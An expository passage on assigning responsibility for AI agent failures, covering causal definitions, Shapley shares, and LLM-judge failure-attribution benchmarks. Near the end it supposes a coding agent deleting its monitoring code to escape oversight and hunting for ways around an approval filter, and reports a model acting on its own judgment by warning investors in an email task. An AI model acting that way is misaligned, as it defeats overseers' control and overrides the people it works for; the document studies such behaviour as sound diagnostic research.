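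Triantafyllou and colleagues used a version of the card game Goofspiel to see how often the definitions disagree. Two agents play against two opponents, and in each round the team whose cards have the higher total wins a prize card. For each hand size from four to eight cards, the researchers examined 50 games that the agents had failed to win. With six cards each, the two agents take 12 actions in total. In at least half of the six-card games, the modified definition counted two or more actions as parts of causes when the agent's information would have changed, and the but-for test counted three or more such actions.

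In the most affected games, correcting such cases changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50% to 112%, depending on how the researchers measured responsibility. The experiment cannot establish which definition is right, because the researchers judged mistakes by their own two requirements, which were motivated by the poison examples.

### Degrees of responsibility

An election won by 11 votes to 0 is another case with no single but-for cause, since no voter could have changed the result alone. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the six could have. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a degree:

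```
degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)
k = the smallest number of other changes needed before this fact
    makes the difference to the outcome
```

A fact that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people have to switch before a given voter's vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds that after a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter's degree would be 1/501.

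In the original collision, the aisle, the floor and the speed each have a degree of 1. A degree measures how close a fact came to deciding the outcome by itself, so the degrees are not shares of a total and can add up to 3. With the second robot present, the first robot's speed matters only if we also hold the second robot's near miss in place, which counts as one more change and lowers the speed's degree to 1/2. The second robot's degree is 0 in the model that records which robot hit the worker.

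One agent may take several of the actions that lead to a failure. To calculate an agent's degree of responsibility, Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the number of its actions in a cause by the total number of actions in that cause and its background conditions. If there are several causes, they take the largest fraction. For example, if preventing a failure would have required one agent to change two of its actions and another to change one, and all three actions belong to the cause, the agents' degrees of responsibility are 2/3 and 1/3.

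This measure can give an agent a lower degree of responsibility for being more determined to do harm. An assassin who poisons the water at his first chance, but would not have used a second, has a degree of 1. If he would also have used the second, his degree drops to 1/2, because preventing the death takes two changes. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving changes to an agent's own background actions out of the count, so both assassins have a degree of 1.

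They also replace the largest fraction with a weighted average over all the causes in which an agent might be involved. One five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative and its background conditions. Most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other as the weights accounted for more of this detail. An analyst using this average should therefore choose the weights before seeing how they divide responsibility between the agents.

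### Searching for the causes

Finding all these causes takes a lot of computation. An analyst may have to try every combination of variables to hold fixed, and 30 variables allow about a billion combinations. Halpern proved that checking whether even a single fact is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For agents, the analyst may also have to try many combinations of alternative actions.

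Triantafyllou and Radanovic approximate the degrees of responsibility with a tree search. The program chooses a time step, an agent and an alternative action, and then either adds another change or stops to see whether the outcome is different. It uses three ideas to save time:

- Once a set of changes prevents the failure, the program skips any larger set that contains it, because the larger set cannot be minimal.
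- It spends more time on branches where earlier attempts found high degrees of responsibility, concentrating on a different agent in each round.
- It also favours changes that bring the losing team closer to winning, since a further change might then reverse the result.

They tested it on Goofspiel and simplified versions of two trick-taking games, Euchre and Spades, with 50 lost games per setting and 10 searches of each game. They counted the game steps each search simulated and ignored causes that required more than four changes. With ten cards per player, the search always found the exact degrees within 420,000 steps in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades. An exhaustive search of a single game could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades.

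That comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage. An exhaustive search often reaches the right answer long before it finishes, and needs the remaining steps only to confirm that nothing better exists. To first reach the right answer, the tree search needed about a fifth as many steps as an exhaustive search of the same tree in one setting, and at least 30% fewer in several others. An analyst who doesn't already know the answer also can't tell when the tree search has found it.

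These tests gave the program the exact luck of each game. When it had to infer the luck from the record, using ten samples per game, it came within 0.25 of the right degree for both agents in more than 75% of searches. An error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1 and could make an agent's degree appear to be 3/4 when it is 1/2.

### Dividing the collision among three facts

To divide responsibility into shares, we need numbers that add up to the whole. In the original case with one robot, the chance of a collision was 0.12 before the run and 1 once all three facts were in place, so the shares must add up to the increase of 0.88.

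One approach is to hold two of the facts fixed, redraw the other, and see how much the chance of a collision falls:

```
redraw the aisle:   1 − 0.8 = 0.2
redraw the floor:   1 − 0.3 = 0.7
redraw the speed:   1 − 0.5 = 0.5
                    total     1.4
```

The total is too large because each fact is credited with an effect that also needed the other two. Keeping one fact and redrawing the other two gives a total that is too small. Keeping only the short aisle raises the chance of a collision from 0.12 to 0.15, keeping only the wet floor raises it to 0.40, and keeping only the high speed raises it to 0.24. These increases add up to 0.43.

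The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of cooperation among players in a game, is an average between these extremes. To compute it, we fix the facts one at a time, note how much each one raises the chance of a collision, and average each fact's increases over every possible order. For example, fixing the floor first raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.40. Fixing the speed next raises it to 0.80, and then fixing the aisle raises it to 1.

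| Order in which we fix the facts | Aisle | Floor | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle, floor, speed | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Aisle, speed, floor | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Floor, aisle, speed | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Floor, speed, aisle | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Speed, aisle, floor | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Speed, floor, aisle | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.103 | 0.478 | 0.298 |

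Each row adds up to 0.88, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. As percentages of that total, the aisle gets 12%, the floor 54% and the speed 34%.

The top row shows the shares in time order, which made the speed the decisive step, but the Shapley values rank the floor first. In any order, fixing the aisle multiplies the chance of a collision by 1/0.8 = 1.25, fixing the floor multiplies it by 1/0.3 = 3.33, and fixing the speed doubles it. Multiplying by the same factor adds more when the chance is already high, so a fact gets more credit the later we fix it. Time order always puts the speed last, whereas the Shapley value gives each fact every position equally often. With positions balanced this way, the floor gets the largest share because it has the largest factor.

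Both calculations are correct. Shares in time order work for finding when the run was lost, because they follow the chances as they changed during the run. Shapley values are better for dividing the failure among conditions whose order was incidental, such as a puddle that might have formed before or after the robot set off.

Like the earlier ranking by averages, the Shapley values depend on what we compare the run with. If we replace each unfixed fact with its safe value (long aisle, dry floor, slow driving) instead of redrawing it, the chance of a collision stays at 0 until all three bad facts are in place. Each fact is the last one added in two of the six orders, so each gets one third, the same three-way tie that the but-for test gave.

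### Estimating the shares by rerunning an agent

For a language-model agent, Shah estimates the Shapley values from reruns. His tool holds some steps at their recorded actions, lets the model choose the others again, and counts how often the run fails. It holds the steps in random orders, pairs each order with its reverse to reduce noise, and averages how much holding each step adds to the failure rate.

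Sampling is necessary because a 20-step run has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Even sampling only 50 orders, with 20 reruns for each set of fixed steps, would take 50 × 21 × 20 = 21,000 reruns. A common shortcut is to stop working through an order once the remaining steps seem to make little difference. Shah avoids this shortcut because it could miss a late step that matters.

As with his single-step rule, Shah tested the estimator on an invented model, this time one that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for the other, with a sum of 0.909. The correct sum is 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time. We can then calculate the exact share of each:

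```
chance of failure with neither step fixed:  0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
with one fixed:   0.30     with both fixed:   1
share of each = ½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455
```

The program does the arithmetic correctly, but this is little evidence of how it would perform on a real agent. The agreement between the two sums doesn't show that the shares are right, because the contributions in any order add up to the difference between the chance with every step fixed and the chance with none fixed. The model also has only a few steps and involves no language model or tools.

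With a real agent, most of the orderings would create a problem that invented models like this one don't have, because they require holding a later action fixed while redrawing an earlier one. For the customer-support agent, this could mean forcing it to refund a purchase that, in the redrawn run, it never looked up. The tool can still compute a failure rate for such a run, but that rate describes behavior the agent would never produce. Time order avoids this because every redrawn step comes after the fixed ones.

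### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can also lead to a failure indirectly, by changing what other agents do later. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates this indirect effect from the action's effect on the environment.

Their main example uses a simulator of patients with sepsis, in which an AI system recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. For one failed treatment, they estimate that the patient would have recovered with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. Part of this improvement would have come from the patient's response, and part from the different decisions the AI and clinician would then have made.

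Simulating a mixed case separates the two. The patient responds as if the original treatment had gone ahead, but the AI and the clinician make the later decisions they would have made after the new treatment.

```
total effect     = outcome(new treatment, new decisions) − outcome(old, old)
through agents   = outcome(old treatment, new decisions) − outcome(old, old)
through patient  = outcome(new treatment, new decisions) − outcome(old treatment, new decisions)
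```

The last two lines always add up to the first. Here the agents account for 0.374 (45.6%) and the patient for 0.446 (54.4%).

The split between the two routes depends on which one we change first, much as the robot's shares depend on the order of the facts. Suppose a dispatcher could have sent the warehouse robot down another aisle, where the floor was dry and the robot would also have driven slowly. Either difference alone would have prevented the collision. If we change the robot's later decisions first, they account for the whole effect and the floor for none of it, and changing the floor first reverses this. Triantafyllou and colleagues follow the reasonable convention of always changing the agents' decisions first.

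The method then uses Shapley values to divide the agents' part of the effect among the individual agents. It divides the environment's part among the later states, according to how much knowing the chance factors at each state would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the sepsis example, the AI gets a larger share of the agents' part than the clinician, and nearly all of the environment's part goes to the patient's condition at step 13.

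They also tested 8,728 alternative actions from failed sepsis treatments, each of which would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. When they measured the effect through each agent separately and added the results, the sum differed from the effect through both agents together by up to 95%. The Shapley values always added up to the correct total, as they must mathematically. The simulated clinician's share fell as the clinician overrode the AI less often, and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

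In another experiment, a language model planner instructed two agents that carried objects around a grid. When the researchers forced one agent to pick up a different object, the planner gave a new instruction about where to deliver it. The planner still got no credit, because it could affect the grid only through the agents that followed its instructions. The same limitation would leave an orchestrating agent that works only by instructing others with no credit, even if its instructions were the main cause of the outcome.

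All these figures rely on an assumption about how luck carries over from the recorded run to the alternative one, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call noise monotonicity. They note that real systems often violate such assumptions and suggest using bounds instead of single numbers, although the shares might then no longer add up.

### The power to prevent a failure

Another way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the outcome. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) prove in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* that, under the modified definition, a group's choices are an actual cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have prevented it if everyone else acted as the causal model prescribes.

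The answer can change if the others might behave differently. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) draws on work by Christel Baier and colleagues that treats a failed run as a game. A coalition of participants may change its decisions, while the others repeat what they did as long as the run stays on its recorded path. The coalition wins if it can avoid the failure. A participant's backward responsibility, meaning its responsibility for a failure that has already happened, is its Shapley value in this game. The Shapley value serves here as a power index, measuring how often a participant turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

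In a railway example, Alice can send a train to a particular track by herself, while Bob and Charlie can do so only together. If these are the only ways to win, Alice completes a winning coalition in four of the six orders in which the three can join, so her value is 2/3. Bob and Charlie each get 1/6.

Once a coalition leaves the recorded path, participants outside it may face decisions that never arose in the actual run. The pessimistic version of the measure assumes they will steer towards the failure, and the optimistic version assumes they will help to avoid it. Suppose the second robot had working brakes and could have stopped after the first robot missed the worker. Under the pessimistic version, the second robot would have stopped only if it belonged to the coalition, so saving the worker takes both robots and each has a responsibility of 1/2. Under the optimistic version, the second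 robot would have stopped even outside the coalition, so the first has a responsibility of 1 and the second has 0.

The optimistic version seems fairer to a robot that never touched anyone, but in any given run it assigns the same amount to every participant who has any responsibility and zero to the rest. In the original collision, the aisle, the floor and the speed would each get one third under both versions.

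A group's power to prevent an outcome also depends on what the group knows. Baier, Funke and Majumdar account for this in their definition of strategic backward responsibility (*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, 2021). At some point in the run, the group must have had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome in every situation it could not tell apart from the real one. No smaller group within it can have had the same power.

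The warehouse robot meets this condition. It could not see whether the floor was wet, but driving slowly was safe either way. Now suppose it had to drive fast, exactly one of the two aisles was wet, and it could not tell which. It picked the wet one and hit the worker. The choice of aisle is a but-for cause, since the other aisle would have been safe. But no choice was safe in both situations the robot had to consider, so it had no strategic responsibility.

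### Responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility assumes full knowledge of the facts. Their degree of blame is instead the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely it considered each one.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who it is. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each had the same reason to think he might have the live bullet.

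For the warehouse robot, driving fast has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the collision. Suppose that the robot knew it was in the short aisle with the worker ahead, and that the floor there is wet 30% of the time. Driving fast would cause a collision if the floor was wet and do no harm if it was dry:

```
blame = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3
```

The blame would be 1 if a sensor had correctly reported the wet floor, and 0 if a faulty sensor had led the robot to believe the floor was dry. The collision and its causes are the same in all three cases. The calculation has to use what the robot believed before it chose its speed, because after the collision anyone can infer that the floor was wet.

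An agent can also deserve blame without being a cause. When it takes 80 kg of pollutant to kill the fish, the company that dumped 60 kg made no difference. But if it didn't know how much the other company was dumping, it had to allow that its 60 kg could be decisive, so it gets some of the blame.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest combining blame with their division of effects. In the sepsis example, the clinician might reasonably have foreseen how the patient would respond but not how the AI would, especially with an unfamiliar version of the AI. The clinician would then receive 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10, made up of the 54.4% that passed through the patient and about 19% that passed through the clinician's own later decisions. The figure depends on a judgement about what the clinician should have foreseen, which the method cannot provide.

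The definition of blame also takes an agent's beliefs as given, even if the agent formed them carelessly. A coding agent that never opened the configuration file may have believed its command was harmless, and its degree of blame would then be low. The analyst can separately ask whether the agent should have opened the file, treating the failure to open it as an earlier decision with its own causes and degree of blame.

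The right repair depends on what the robot's sensor reported. If it reported a wet floor and the robot drove fast anyway, the developer needs to change how the robot chooses its speed. If it wrongly reported a dry floor, driving fast was still a cause of the collision, but training the robot to drive more slowly on dry floors would leave the faulty sensor in place.

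## Naming the cause by reading the record

Rerunning an agent to find the cause of a failure can take hundreds of continuations, and some runs will not replay exactly. An analyst may also be unable to rerun the agent at all, for example because it was working on a customer's computer or the provider has withdrawn the model. The analyst can instead read the log or have a language model read it. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying which agent or step caused the failure, and they call a language model that does this a "judge".

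### The task that Who&When set

Most recent work on this task builds on Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, each labeled with one agent and one step. The runs from automatically assembled teams of agents average 9 steps, and the rest, from hand-built systems, average 29.

The label marks the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write this out as a procedure:

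```
step t is a decisive error if the run succeeds when we
    keep everything before step t as it was,
    replace the action at step t with a feasible correct one, and
    let the system continue from there
label = the earliest decisive error
```

(A decisive error in this sense need not be the decisive step of the earlier sections, where the agent's chance of success falls most.)

The definition describes an experiment, but someone who only reads the log has to imagine the result. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) raises this objection and adds that failures often come from several errors that compound. Its annotators therefore marked every step that seemed to contribute to a failure, and discussed unclear cases until they agreed. This allows a failure to have more than one cause, but the labels are still judgements made from reading the log.

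The definition also doesn't specify what counts as a feasible correction. If the correction may contain the answer to the task, correcting the first step will usually make the run succeed, so the label would usually be step 1. Annotators presumably imagine a more limited correction, such as what a competent agent would have done with the same information, but they may not all imagine the same one.

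Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a judge:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads the log in order and says after each step whether it was the mistake, stopping at the first yes.
- **Binary search:** the judge says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on.

For a run of 130 steps, the three methods take one question, up to 130 questions and about seven questions, respectively. In 2025 the best of them named the right step about 14% of the time. That figure comes from models that are now old, though people still cite it as evidence that judges cannot do the task.

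### Accuracy in 2026

Newer models have not improved every score. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the three original methods and several newer ones with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The tests used all of Who&When and 300 text runs from its much larger successor, Who&When Pro. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within one step | Who&When Pro, exact step |
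|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 14.7–17.9% | 46.2–46.7% | 68.3–71.7% |
| Step by step | 22.3–27.2% | 41.3–41.8% | 66.0–71.7% |
| Binary search | 31.5–37.5% | 44.6–49.5% | 64.3–70.3% |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7% | 55.4–57.1% | 76.3–80.3% |

Judges that read the whole log at once still score about as well as the best method did in 2025. But about 30% of their answers miss by exactly one step, compared with 4% to 7% for DeFA. That would be strange if the judges were simply misunderstanding the log. They may often find the right event but give the wrong step number, or name the message just before or after the one the annotator marked. If so, the exact-step score understates what they noticed.

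DeFA first has a language model map which earlier results each step used, then list suspicious steps and trace where each error came from and what it affected. In a final prompt, the model chooses which correction would have saved the run. In one Who&When example, a browsing agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the number of films they share as five. The table contained a sixth, *Demon Slayer*, which the second agent overlooked. The chain from 12 to 16 to 19 lets the model check the second agent's comparison against the table, and it correctly names step 16. When Deng and colleagues removed these links from the final prompt but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

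Long runs, the ones a developer would most like to avoid reading, are still hard to diagnose. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA named the right step only 17.2% of the time, though every other method in the comparison did worse.

Some commercial models do much better with simple prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) reports a best step accuracy of 52.4% on the short Who&When runs, by GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.3% on the long ones, by Claude Opus 4.8. Judging from the percentages, the study tested 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so 39.3% is 11 correct answers. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 long runs but the right step in only 10. Developers can therefore rely on a judge more for identifying the agent than for identifying the step.

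Zheng and colleagues also suggest that a model's internal activations contain information about a failure that its answers leave out. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick the labelled step from a small model's activations. On the short runs, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 named the right step at most 14% of the time when prompted, but the probe found it 48% of the time. However, the probe was trained on other labelled runs and the prompted model was not, so the probe may have learned which kinds of step annotators tend to mark rather than how to work out why a run failed.

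### Failures with a planted cause

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failures themselves. For *Who&When Pro* (2026), Jiale Liu and colleagues replayed the first part of a successful run exactly, injected an error at the next step, and let the agent continue. This gave them 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks, some involving images or video. According to Jin and colleagues, Liu's team kept an injection only if it turned the success into a failure.

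The label is then based on an event in the simulator instead of what an annotator imagines. The steps before the injection were good enough for the original run to succeed, so the first serious mistake is probably the injected one.

The label can still be wrong if the agent's behaviour is random. Suppose half of all injected errors ruin the run and the other half are harmless, but 20% of continuations would fail even without an error. Out of 1,000 injections, 500 runs fail because of the error and another 100 fail by chance. An analyst who attributes all 600 failures to the injected error is wrong about one in six. Continuing several times from the same point without the error would show how often runs fail by chance.

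Judges score far higher on these runs than on the original benchmark. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, the same models using the same all-at-once method scored about 16% on the original and about 70% on these runs. The Pro runs tend to be shorter, and their labels are less open to dispute, which would explain part of the difference. The planted errors may also be easier to spot.

Xu and Gao (2026) tested that last possibility in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. In one run of a text-based household game, an agent declares that a book is ready to be placed, although step 7 shows that the book wasn't there. A judge should have to compare the two steps to see the mistake. Xu and Gao trained a classifier that can't compare steps, because it scores each one only on its word frequencies, without seeing the task or any other step. If this classifier still finds the errors, a high score on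 the benchmark doesn't show that a judge understood the run.

They tested it on the two text-based systems in Who&When Pro whose logs include the agent's reasoning. These systems account for 57% of the benchmark's 6,257 text runs. For ALFAgent, which plays the household game, it found the planted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. For smolagents, it found the error in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from the reasoning text alone. Ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now" revealed the errors. This is probably because the benchmark plants an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and a model told to go wrong writes a little differently.

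Another flaw in ALFAgent's logs is that the agent records no reasoning in the steps after the planted error, so in 310 of the 311 runs the error is the last step with reasoning. To check whether judges exploit this cue, Xu and Gao wrote plausible reasoning into the empty steps, which moves the last step with reasoning but leaves the error in place.

Judges that had not been trained on the benchmark lost at most 9 percentage points. Xu and Gao also fine-tuned judges on its labels, and these scored 99.7% to 100% on the original logs but then lost between 31 and 99 points. The fine-tuned judges had learned where the reasoning stops, which no one could have told from their original scores. Rewording the planted error also barely changed the scores of the two untrained judges tested. So the scores of judges that have never seen the labels are more believable than those of trained ones, at least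 on ALFAgent, the only text system on which Xu and Gao ran judges.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, lets researchers compare planted and natural failures. The method being tested reads the log as it grows and has to raise an alarm at the turn where the run first goes wrong.

| Method | All 163 failures | 108 planted errors | 55 natural failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 77.8% | 30.9% |
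| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 63.9% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| Word classifier that sees one turn at a time | 50.3% | 65.7% | 20.0% |

The overall scores depend on the share of planted errors in the test. The probe comes first only if that share is above 63%, and here it is 66%. For a developer whose agent fails by itself, the relevant scores are in the last column, where the probe does much worse than either prompted model.

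The type of task may explain some of this gap, because every coding failure in AFTraj is planted and most of the natural failures come from tool-using agents. Among the tool-using runs alone, the probe's advantage on planted errors shrinks from 47 points to 8.5, which could be due to chance. A separate test on 468 tool-using runs supports the suspicion about wording. On planted errors, a classifier given a turn's words beat one given only features such as the turn's position and length, but it did not on natural errors.

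Planted errors also differ from natural failures in that each run gets one error at one step, whereas the chance of success fell gradually in most of the natural failures that Shen and colleagues measured. A judge that is excellent at finding a single planted error could therefore still be poor at diagnosing a run that went wrong gradually.

### What the log leaves out

A judge can only use what is in the record. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) points out that existing benchmarks include what the agents wrote but omit the inputs and context that developers use when debugging. If an agent overlooks a warning, the log may show its confident wrong answer but not the warning. The judge then can't tell whether the agent ignored the warning or never received it, and these two failures need different fixes.

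When Xu and Gao deleted the agent's reasoning from the ALFAgent logs but kept all the actions and observations, the accuracy of three untrained judges fell from between 56% and 59% to between 11% and 15%. The drop probably overstates how much the reasoning helps judges with natural failures, since the planted instruction may affect the reasoning more than anything else in the log.

### Judges compared with measured chances of success

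Agreement with a label shows only that a judge reads the log as the annotator did. Shen and colleagues could compare judges with measurements instead, because they had restarted their coding agent at points throughout 47 failed runs and measured how its chance of success changed. They gave the logs to GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3, along with logs from ten successful runs, and asked each model for the earliest mistake. They didn't tell the models that some runs had succeeded.

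A human annotator with a software-engineering background labelled 30 of the failed runs and the ten successful ones, without knowing the outcomes or the judges' answers. The next table shows where the labels on failed runs fell. (Where the restarts had not narrowed the largest drop to a single step, a label anywhere in the remaining interval counts as correct.)

| Position of the label | Four judges | Human annotator |
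|---|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 | 3 |
| At the largest drop | 7 | 2 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 10 |
| "No mistake" | 26 | 7 |
| Total | 188 | 30 |

Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the decisive step. The restart procedure finds the exact step only about 28% of the time, so a reader who always knew the answer would probably have matched the procedure's answer about 50 times. Noise in the procedure therefore can't explain a score of 7.

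Shen and colleagues also measured the chance of success just before and just after 95 of the steps that judges had labelled. It did not fall at 64 of them, fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by more at only 4. Most of these measurements used 16 continuations on each side, so they could have missed a small drop at some of the 64 steps, but would rarely have missed a large one.

The human annotator did little better. Shen and colleagues could check 10 of the human's labels, and at 5 of them the chance of success did not fall. More than half of the human's labels came after the largest drop, too late to help a controller. With only one annotator, we can't tell how typical this is. But it suggests that the task is hard partly because the step that loses the run often looks harmless in the log. Only 6% of the decisive steps were edits, but 31% of the judges' labels fell on edits, where a wrong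 idea becomes visible in the code.

The judges also differed in how often they marked mistakes in successful runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each did so in 8 of the 10, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, 3 for o3 and 1 for the human. Some of those mistakes may be real, because an agent can make an error and recover. But they can't have caused a failure, and a developer has little reason to believe any particular report from a judge that finds a mistake in almost every run. The two GPT-6 judges were more consistent, however. Given the same 20 logs three times, they repeated their answer on 15 and 19 of them, while GPT-5.5 and o3 did so on 6 and 5.

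Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. The two GPT-6 models gave the same answer for 52 of 57 logs, but they are closely related. Among the less similar models, no pair agreed on more than 21. If a developer takes a vote among several related models, the votes may not be independent.

The judges' answers are still better than guesses. Shen and colleagues calculated what share of the total loss of success lies within one step of each answer. The average was 16% for the GPT-6 judges, 4% for a step picked at random, and 7% for always naming the agent's first edit. The four judges, all from one company, had similar results on the second, weaker agent, where 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step.

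### Several defensible answers

A low score against one label can also mean that the question has more than one good answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts their starting with code. The two analysts will blame different steps of the same run without either having misread it.

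In and colleagues built a benchmark of 289 failed runs around this idea. They hired three experts after technical interviews and test cases. Each expert independently reviewed every step and recorded whether it helped cause the failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead. The benchmark ranks the steps by how many experts blamed them, so a developer can start with those that all three blamed. The experts disagreed about the responsible step in up to about 60% of cases.

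Disagreement on that scale limits what any score against a single label can mean. If one expert would match another only 40% of the time, a judge as good as an expert would score about 40%, which is close to the best 2026 result on the long Who&When runs. (The comparison is loose, because the experts could mark several steps per run, but both benchmarks draw on similar systems and tasks.)

Language models agreed well with experts when In and colleagues asked the models for several answers and compared these with all the experts' labels and explanations. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made model judges look worse than they are.

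That seems partly right, but scores rise automatically when there are more guesses and more accepted answers. In a run of 30 steps with one accepted step, a random guess is right 3% of the time. If there are three accepted steps and a judge may name five, random choices hit at least one of them 43% of the time:

```
1 − (27 × 26 × 25 × 24 × 23) / (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ≈ 0.43
```

A score of this kind must therefore be compared with the score random answers would get. The explanations help because an expert's reason is harder to match by luck than the expert's choice of step. But even perfect agreement with a panel would only show that judges reason about logs as experts do. In the one study that checked an expert reader against reruns, the expert usually missed the step where the run was lost.

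### Should the first mistake be the largest loss?

The warehouse collision shows why these answers can differ without anyone being wrong. Under Jin and colleagues' procedure, the label is the choice of aisle, because it is the earliest action whose correction would have saved the worker, but the chance of success fell most at the choice of speed. Neither version of the labelling task allows the wet floor as an answer, because a judge has to name something the agent did.

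Deng and colleagues word the definition slightly differently, as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Under this wording, the answer depends on what counts as an error. The short aisle is safe 85% of the time, so one reader may see nothing wrong with taking it and blame the robot's speed. Another may think that a robot that can't see puddles should stay out of an aisle with people in it. Rerunning the simulation can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how the robot should behave.

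The largest loss and the first mistake can also fall at different steps for other reasons. A mistake that a coding agent makes in every run, such as skipping the tests, causes no drop in the measured chance of success. In the matplotlib run, the agent lost its chance of success with a reasonable file search. A reader who marks the skipped tests but not the search has judged both actions sensibly, but would score badly against the measured curve.

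Shen and colleagues let the agent choose again at each labelled step, but did not replace its action with a better one. Their comparison therefore does not directly test the Who&When definition, which would require correcting the action and rerunning, with the controls that any repair needs. It also does not show that judges are bad at recognising mistakes.

The comparison does count against using labels to decide when to restart an agent. Restarting at the judges' labels would have lowered the expected success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because a judge that finds mistakes in successful runs would interrupt those runs too. The largest loss, or the point of no return, is the right target for restarts. A list of mistakes, including habitual ones, is more useful for rewriting an agent's instructions.

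The choice between these targets in a benchmark also affects which judge appears best. Shen and colleagues included a small model, GPT-6 Luna, for contrast. It ranked first among the methods by agreement with other judges, but fourth by how much of the drop in the chance of success occurred near the step it named.

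## Testing which part of the scenario or of the agent's reasoning produced the behaviour

Restarting the warehouse robot showed that its chance of a safe run fell most when it chose to drive fast, but not why it made that choice. In the equations, the speed depends only on a random number. But if a language model drives the robot, the model reads its instructions and writes out some reasoning before it chooses. An analyst can change the instructions or the reasoning and see whether the choice changes.

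Suppose the instructions say to deliver the box by noon and to drive slowly near people, but the robot drives fast near the worker in half of its runs. It may not have recognised that the worker was near, it may have been unsure which instruction took priority, or it may have understood the rule and prioritised the deadline.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about such investigations, calls a harmful act a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knowingly went against the user's intent. The two need different fixes. If a coding agent deletes the code that monitors it to speed up the program, a filter that holds back destructive commands until someone approves them should be enough. But an agent that deleted the code to escape monitoring would look for a way round the filter.

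### Reading the reasoning, then editing the scenario

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues describe model incrimination, a method for telling such explanations apart. The investigator first reads the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and lists possible explanations. For each one, the investigator changes the part of the scenario that should matter if the explanation is right, reruns the agent many times, and compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without the change. The investigator uses the chain of thought only to form hypotheses, because a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong or incomplete.

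The investigator might notice that the robot often mentions the deadline in its reasoning, and delete the deadline from the instructions. Suppose the robot then drives fast in 10% of runs instead of 50%. The chance of a collision falls from 0.12 to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.024, so the deadline has a large effect. But we still don't know whether the robot was confused about its priorities or knowingly broke the rule, because removing the deadline would slow it down in either case.

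The researchers' paper, *Model Incrimination* (2026), applies the procedure to six simulated environments in which models do something worrying for unclear reasons. The following cases come from their blog posts and partly overlap with those six:

- Kimi K2.5 has to improve an email asking investors for money. It finds a document revealing that the company's main client uses its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, it warns the investors.
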